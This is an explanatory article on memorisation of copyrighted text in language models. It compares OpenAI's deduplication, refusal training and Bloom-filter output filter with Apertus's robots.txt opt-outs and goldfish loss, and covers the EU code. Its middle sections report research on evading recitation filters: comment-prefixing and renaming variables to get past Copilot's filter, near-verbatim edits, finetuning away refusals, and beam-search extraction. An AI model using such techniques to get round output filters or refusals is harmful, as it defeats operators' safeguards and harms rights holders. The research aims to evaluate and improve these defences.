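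OpenAI started removing duplicates with GPT-2 in 2019 and extended the search to near-verbatim copies for GPT-3. For later models, it also looked for phrases that recur in otherwise different documents, such as a passage that many book reviews quote. The step targets this kind of repetition, which is the most likely reason that famous novels are so heavily memorised. Memorisation evidently persisted, because GPT-4o, one of the models in the lawsuit, returned more than two thirds of *Coraline* in long passages after researchers finetuned it.

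### Adjusting the training procedure

OpenAI's software works through every excerpt in a dataset before repeating any, so no excerpt gets extra repetitions by chance. OpenAI also uses dropout, which switches off a random part of the network at each training step, and weight decay, which keeps shrinking the parameters slightly. Both are standard ways to discourage overfitting.

These two techniques are a weak remedy for memorisation, because large models memorise a good deal of text before they start to overfit. OpenAI's main measure of training progress, a model's accuracy in predicting text held out from training, can therefore keep improving while the model memorises novels. *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!* (Hans, Wen and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research in which neither technique was enough to prevent memorisation.

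### Training the model to refuse

After this main stage of training, OpenAI trains its models to recognise and decline requests for copyrighted text. The company says its internal evaluations found the method "enormously successful", and that it kept improving the method through 2023 and 2024.

The experiments on commercial chatbots support part of this claim, since GPT-4.1 refused to continue a novel while three competing models continued it. But they also suggest that refusal training leaves the memorised text in the model, and finetuning can make the model reproduce much of it again, as happened with Llama 3.1.

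### The Bloom filter

OpenAI describes its output filter as a fail-safe. Comparing every answer with trillions of words of training text would take too long, so the filter uses a Bloom filter, a compact record of a set of items that stores none of the items themselves. It relies on hash functions, fixed rules that turn any piece of text into a number that looks random. It works as follows:

1. Start with a long row of bits, all set to 0.
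2. To record a sequence of tokens, run several hash functions on it. Each gives a position in the row. Set the bits at those positions to 1.
3. To check a sequence in an answer, compute its positions in the same way. If any of those bits is 0, the sequence is not in the record. If all of them are 1, treat it as a match.

The filter never misses a recorded sequence, because recording it set all its bits to 1. It can raise a false alarm if other sequences happen to have set the same bits. With b bits for each recorded sequence and j hash functions, the chance of a false alarm is about

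f = (1 − e^(−j/b))^j.

The expression in brackets is the share of bits that are 1 once the filter is full, and a false alarm needs j of them. The best value of j is about 0.69 × b, so ten bits per entry call for seven hash functions:

f = (1 − e^(−0.7))^7 ≈ 0.503^7 ≈ 0.0082, or about 1 in 120.

At that setting, a record of ten billion sequences takes only 12.5 gigabytes.

Whether a false-alarm rate of 1 in 120 is acceptable depends on what happens after a match. An answer of 500 tokens contains 491 overlapping ten-token sequences, so about four would match by accident. If the software only replaces a token each time, the user will hardly notice. If it cancels an answer after a single match, it will cancel 98 per cent of 500-token answers that contain no copied text. With thirty bits per entry, it would cancel about 1 in 3,700 of them. OpenAI's account of the filter doesn't give its size,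 the length of the sequences or the consequence of a match.

The filter covers only the training sequences that OpenAI's internal tests found its models were more likely to repeat. It does not block passages that the tests missed. This could matter for a book like *Beloved*, which Llama 3.1 70B reproduced far more readily from long prompts than from short ones. However, if a publisher supplied an article, OpenAI could add it to the filter without retraining anything. Because the filter stores no text, it cannot identify the source of a matching passage, so it can block a Wikipedia paragraph but cannot credit it.

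### Why blocking exact copies is not enough

Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, tested how much such a filter achieves even when it works perfectly. They first tried GitHub Copilot with its setting for blocking matches to public code turned on. Given the opening of a well-known function from the video game Quake, Copilot stopped before completing it. When the researchers put a comment mark at the start of each line, it wrote out the whole function as comments. When they translated the variable names into French, it reproduced the function with French names.

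Some copies got through without any such trick. When prompted with widely repeated text, Copilot sometimes reproduced the original with a misspelling, different capitalisation or changed spacing, and any of these was enough to avoid a match.

The researchers then built a stricter filter for the GPT-Neo models, whose training data, the Pile, is public. They recorded every ten-token sequence that occurs at least ten times in the Pile. This took 1.6 gigabytes, compared with 40.5 gigabytes for all ten-token sequences. Before the model added a token, the software checked whether it would complete a recorded sequence. If so, the software blocked that token and the model had to choose another.

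This filter made the output much less like the training text, especially for passages with many copies, and it worked at every model size. But in some cases the model changed only about one token in ten, so a reader would still recognise the passage as a copy. Ippolito and colleagues also repeated the original GPT-Neo test without a filter, counting close copies as well as exact ones. In the worst case, this doubled the number of memorised passages. They warn that their rule for a close copy, a score on a standard measure of overlapping phrases, probably includes some passages it shouldn't and misses others.

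Later experiments, including the one that got past Google's recitation filter, support the same conclusion. Cooper and colleagues count near-verbatim copies with up to five token edits in 50. Five evenly spaced replacements would leave unchanged runs of only seven or eight tokens, so a filter that looks for ten matching tokens in a row would find no match. The shorter the runs a filter searched for, the more ordinary phrases it would block.

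### Apertus and retroactive opt-outs

Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. The team trained two models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, *Apertus*, 2025). It published the models' parameters, the training code and the scripts for rebuilding the data.

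A developer that checks robots.txt usually does so only when it collects a page, so a later block does not reach the copies in old archives such as Common Crawl's. The Apertus team applied each site's newer instruction to its older pages:

1. It ranked websites by how much text they contributed to two large collections of web pages, and took the top million English and the top million non-English domains.
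2. It fetched each site's robots.txt file as it stood in January 2025.
3. If the file blocked at least one crawler on a list that included those of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Common Crawl, it deleted the site's pages from every crawl back to 2013.

The Apertus filter removed about 8 per cent of the English tokens and 4 per cent of the non-English tokens. Of the blocked English documents the team counted, about 82 per cent came from sites that had blocked OpenAI's crawler and 64 per cent from sites that had blocked Common Crawl's. A developer who relied on Common Crawl to obey robots.txt would therefore have kept more than a third of these documents. The Apertus rule also helps publishers who name only a few crawlers in their robots.txt files. The Dutch publishers lost their case in Amsterdam because they had done this.

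The rule has gaps. The team treated a site as usable if its robots.txt file was unavailable, and it did not check sites outside the two lists. Copies of a blocked newspaper's articles on other websites stayed in unless those sites had also opted out. The team released Apertus 1.5 on 24 July 2026, according to the supercomputing centre CSCS (2026). In the training-data summary for that version, Apertus (2026) reports using the same robots.txt list as before, so opting out after January 2025 apparently had no effect on the new model.

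### The goldfish loss

Removing blocked sites does nothing about memorisation of the text that remains. For that, the team used a method from Hans and colleagues called the goldfish loss. ("Loss" is the measure of error that training reduces.) Ordinary training corrects the model's prediction of every token. The goldfish loss leaves a fixed share of tokens out of the calculation:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ Gᵢ log P(tokenᵢ | all earlier tokens)

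Here Gᵢ is 0 for a token left out of the loss and 1 for any other, and N is the number of tokens included. The model still reads the omitted token as context for later ones, but training never corrects its prediction at that position, so it has to guess there when it later recites the passage.

Choosing the omitted tokens at random would not work for repeated text. If the software left out a random one in 50 each time, a second copy of the passage would reveal nearly everything omitted from the first, and only one token in 2,500 would stay hidden in both. The software therefore makes the choice depend on the text itself:

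1. Take the 50 tokens before the position in question.
2. Multiply their numbers in the model's vocabulary, and use the result to pick an entry from a table of random numbers between 0 and 1.
3. If the entry is below 1/50, leave the next token out.

The same 50 tokens always lead to the same choice, so the software leaves out the same words in identical copies of a text. Hans and colleagues had mostly left out one token in three or four, and based the choice on the previous 13. If the software looked back over too few tokens, the model might never learn a common phrase, and they give the example of "Power" at the end of "the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power". Looking back further avoids this, but leaves too little preceding text to make a choice at the start of a document. In Apertus, roughly the first 50 tokens of each training sequence have no protection.

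### The chance of reciting 1,000 tokens

Suppose Apertus has learned 980 tokens of a 1,000-token passage perfectly and has to guess the other 20. If it guesses each one correctly with probability q, the chance of an exact recitation is

0.98 × 1,000 = 980 tokens recalled, so 1^980 × q^20 = q^20.

The result depends enormously on how predictable the missing words are.

| Chance of guessing each missing token (q) | Where the figure comes from | Chance of reciting all 1,000 tokens |
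|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | An illustrative value in the goldfish paper | 36% |
| 0.5 | The most predictable passage in the unseen novel tested on Llama 3.1 | About 1 in a million |
| 0.08 | Average on Wikipedia text for an 8-billion-parameter goldfish model | About 1 in 10²² |

Exact recitation of ordinary prose at this length is practically impossible, but shorter passages, such as single sentences, are much less safe. At the researchers' usual minimum length of 50 tokens, the chance that a passage contains no omitted token is 0.98^50, or about 36 per cent, so over a third of such passages have no protection.

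The calculation also covers only exact copies. A model that missed one word in 50 and then resumed the passage would produce a copy that was 98 per cent accurate. Only an experiment can show whether a model does this.

### How much Apertus recites

Hernández-Cano and colleagues inserted passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly out-of-copyright books, into the training data between 1 and 128 times. After training, they gave the models the start of each passage and compared the models' next 500 tokens with the original. They scored the match with Rouge-L, which is the length of the longest sequence of tokens that appears in both texts in the same order, divided by the length of the original. The sequence can have gaps, so a copy with one wrong word in 50 would score about 0.98.

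The 70-billion-parameter model scored 0.178 on passages it had never seen and 0.188 on those it had seen 128 times. With greedy decoding, the output often fell into repetitive loops, which could have lowered the scores regardless of memorisation. The team repeated the test with random sampling, which gave more varied text, and the scores were 0.175 and 0.180. Prompts of up to 5,000 tokens made no difference.

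These results are very good, but the goldfish loss may not fully explain them. There is no 70-billion-parameter model trained on the same data without the goldfish loss for comparison. The inserted passages were a tiny part of the 15 trillion training tokens, and the models trained on trillions more tokens after the last of them, which may also have reduced memorisation.

*Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) tested the goldfish loss on smaller models. An ordinary model with 8 billion parameters scored above 0.95 on most passages it had seen 128 times, while those trained with the goldfish loss stayed below 0.4. *Democratizing AI* (2025) tested models with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters that continued training on Wikipedia text. When the loss left out half the tokens, exact recitation fell to about the level for unseen text. It rose slightly in the largest model, probably because that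 model had memorised some of the omitted tokens in its original training, which the goldfish loss cannot undo.

A determined attacker may recover more than these tests suggest. Hans and colleagues tried beam search with 30 candidates on small models. A model trained with one token in three left out of the loss resisted it, but the attack gained more as fewer tokens were left out, and Apertus leaves out only one in 50. The Apertus team tested greedy decoding and random sampling, so beam search is the obvious next test.

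### Repeated texts that vary slightly

Of the 10,672 inserted passages, 22 scored 0.7 or higher. All 22 came from famous texts, including Shakespeare's plays, Keats's poems, the Bible and the US Constitution, which also appear many times elsewhere in the training data.

This happens because the rule chooses which tokens to hide based on the previous 50 tokens, and changing any one of those leads to a new choice. The Gutenberg files break the line about every 21 tokens, while web copies of the same work break it elsewhere or not at all. Every stretch of 50 tokens in the Gutenberg version therefore contains at least two line breaks, so almost every choice differs between the versions, and a token hidden in one is usually visible in the other. If the two versions are masked independently, each token has a 1 in 2,500 chance of being hidden in both, and a 1,000-token passage has a 67 per cent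 chance of containing no token hidden in both (0.9996^1,000).

Hans and colleagues foresaw the problem and recommended standardising spacing and similar details before choosing which tokens to hide. The Apertus software uses the tokens as they are. Standardising them would deal with line breaks, but not with a misquoted word. Looking back 13 tokens would also be less fragile, but might hide more common phrases.

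This gap affects the works that matter most in court. Bestselling novels, the books Llama 3.1 memorised most, also circulate in many slightly different copies. The Gutenberg results do not establish how much of these novels Apertus has memorised. Since the Apertus parameters are public, anyone with the hardware could find out by applying the method used on Llama.

### The cost in capability

A model learns nothing from the tokens it skips, so it needs more text to make up for them. Hans and colleagues left out one token in four and needed 26.7 billion tokens to match ordinary training on 20 billion. Skipping one token in 50 leaves out only about 0.3 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens.

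The Apertus team also trained matched pairs of models on 83 billion tokens, using the goldfish loss for one model in each pair. At 1 billion parameters, the goldfish model scored 32.1 per cent on a school science test and the ordinary one 33.4. At 8 billion, the goldfish model scored higher on that test, 43.0 to 42.2, and on most others. Such small gaps probably mean little. Two of the tests are uninformative because both models scored about as well as guessing would. These results show no large drop in performance from the goldfish loss, though 83 billion tokens is a short training run.

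The 70-billion-parameter Apertus chat model trails its competitors. On tests the team had not used during development, it averaged 51.4 per cent, against 65.8 for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and 58.3 for the smaller OLMo 2 32B, which is also fully open. The goldfish loss is unlikely to explain much of that gap, because Apertus also differs in its training data, about 40 per cent of which is in languages other than English, and in its training as an assistant.

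### Parameters, users and outside checks

OpenAI's refusal training and filter mainly change what users see. Removing duplicates reduces the text stored in the model's parameters, but long passages remain. The Gutenberg evidence suggests that Apertus stores little long verbatim text, except from works that circulate in many versions. Under the Munich court's reasoning, this difference in stored text could determine whether a model is itself an infringing copy.

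The chat logs suggest that ordinary ChatGPT users rarely receive copied text, but it is unclear from the logs how far this is because of the four layers and how far because few people ask for it. Apertus has no second safeguard to catch copied text, so if a chatbot built on it recites the opening of the Constitution or of a novel, the user will see the text unless the company that built the chatbot has added its own safeguard.

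OpenAI could use the goldfish loss too. Hans and colleagues suggest applying it only late in training or to high-risk documents, which would limit its drawbacks. Apertus could not rely on OpenAI's last two safeguards, refusals and filtering, because anyone who downloads a model can finetune away the refusals and leave out the filter.

Outsiders can check Apertus far more easily, because they can download the models and the Gutenberg passages and repeat the tests. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) links to a public list of all that version's training datasets, so an author can look for a particular work. This openness also gives a claimant the evidence that the publishers suing OpenAI spent years trying to get. The goldfish loss doesn't hide a work's use either, since Hans and colleagues could still often tell which articles a goldfish model had trained on.

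The memorisation results above belong to the first version. The team made Apertus 1.5 by continuing to train the original models, on 4 trillion more tokens for the smaller one and 2 trillion for the larger. According to the Apertus model card, it again used methods to prevent memorisation. Version 2.0 is due in 2027, according to Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*

### What the EU code asks for

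The copyright chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) also covers outputs. Developers who sign it commit to "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" that prevent their models from reproducing protected training content in an infringing way. They promise to forbid infringing uses in their terms or, for open-source models, to warn against them in the documentation. The code does not require any particular safeguard.

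An earlier draft also included a measure aimed at memorisation in the model itself, but the final version dropped it, according to COMMUNIA (2025), an association that campaigns for the public domain. A developer can therefore try to meet the commitment with a filter while its model still holds complete novels. The code would not protect that developer from a claim like GEMA's, because a voluntary promise about outputs does not change what counts as a copy under copyright law.

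The EU's AI Office enforces the AI Act, not the code of practice. According to IPWatchdog's *EU Publishes Code of Practice as Deadline for AI Act's Provisions* (2025), the Act's rules for general-purpose models became enforceable on 2 August 2026 for new models and will be enforceable a year later for those already on the market by August 2025. The first Apertus model came out in September 2025, so the earlier date applies to it, while the 2027 date applies to GPT-4o. The Office can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

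The Office has had these powers for only four months, so it is not yet clear how strictly it will read "appropriate and proportionate". A natural test case would be a filter that catches exact copies but lets through a version with one word in ten changed.
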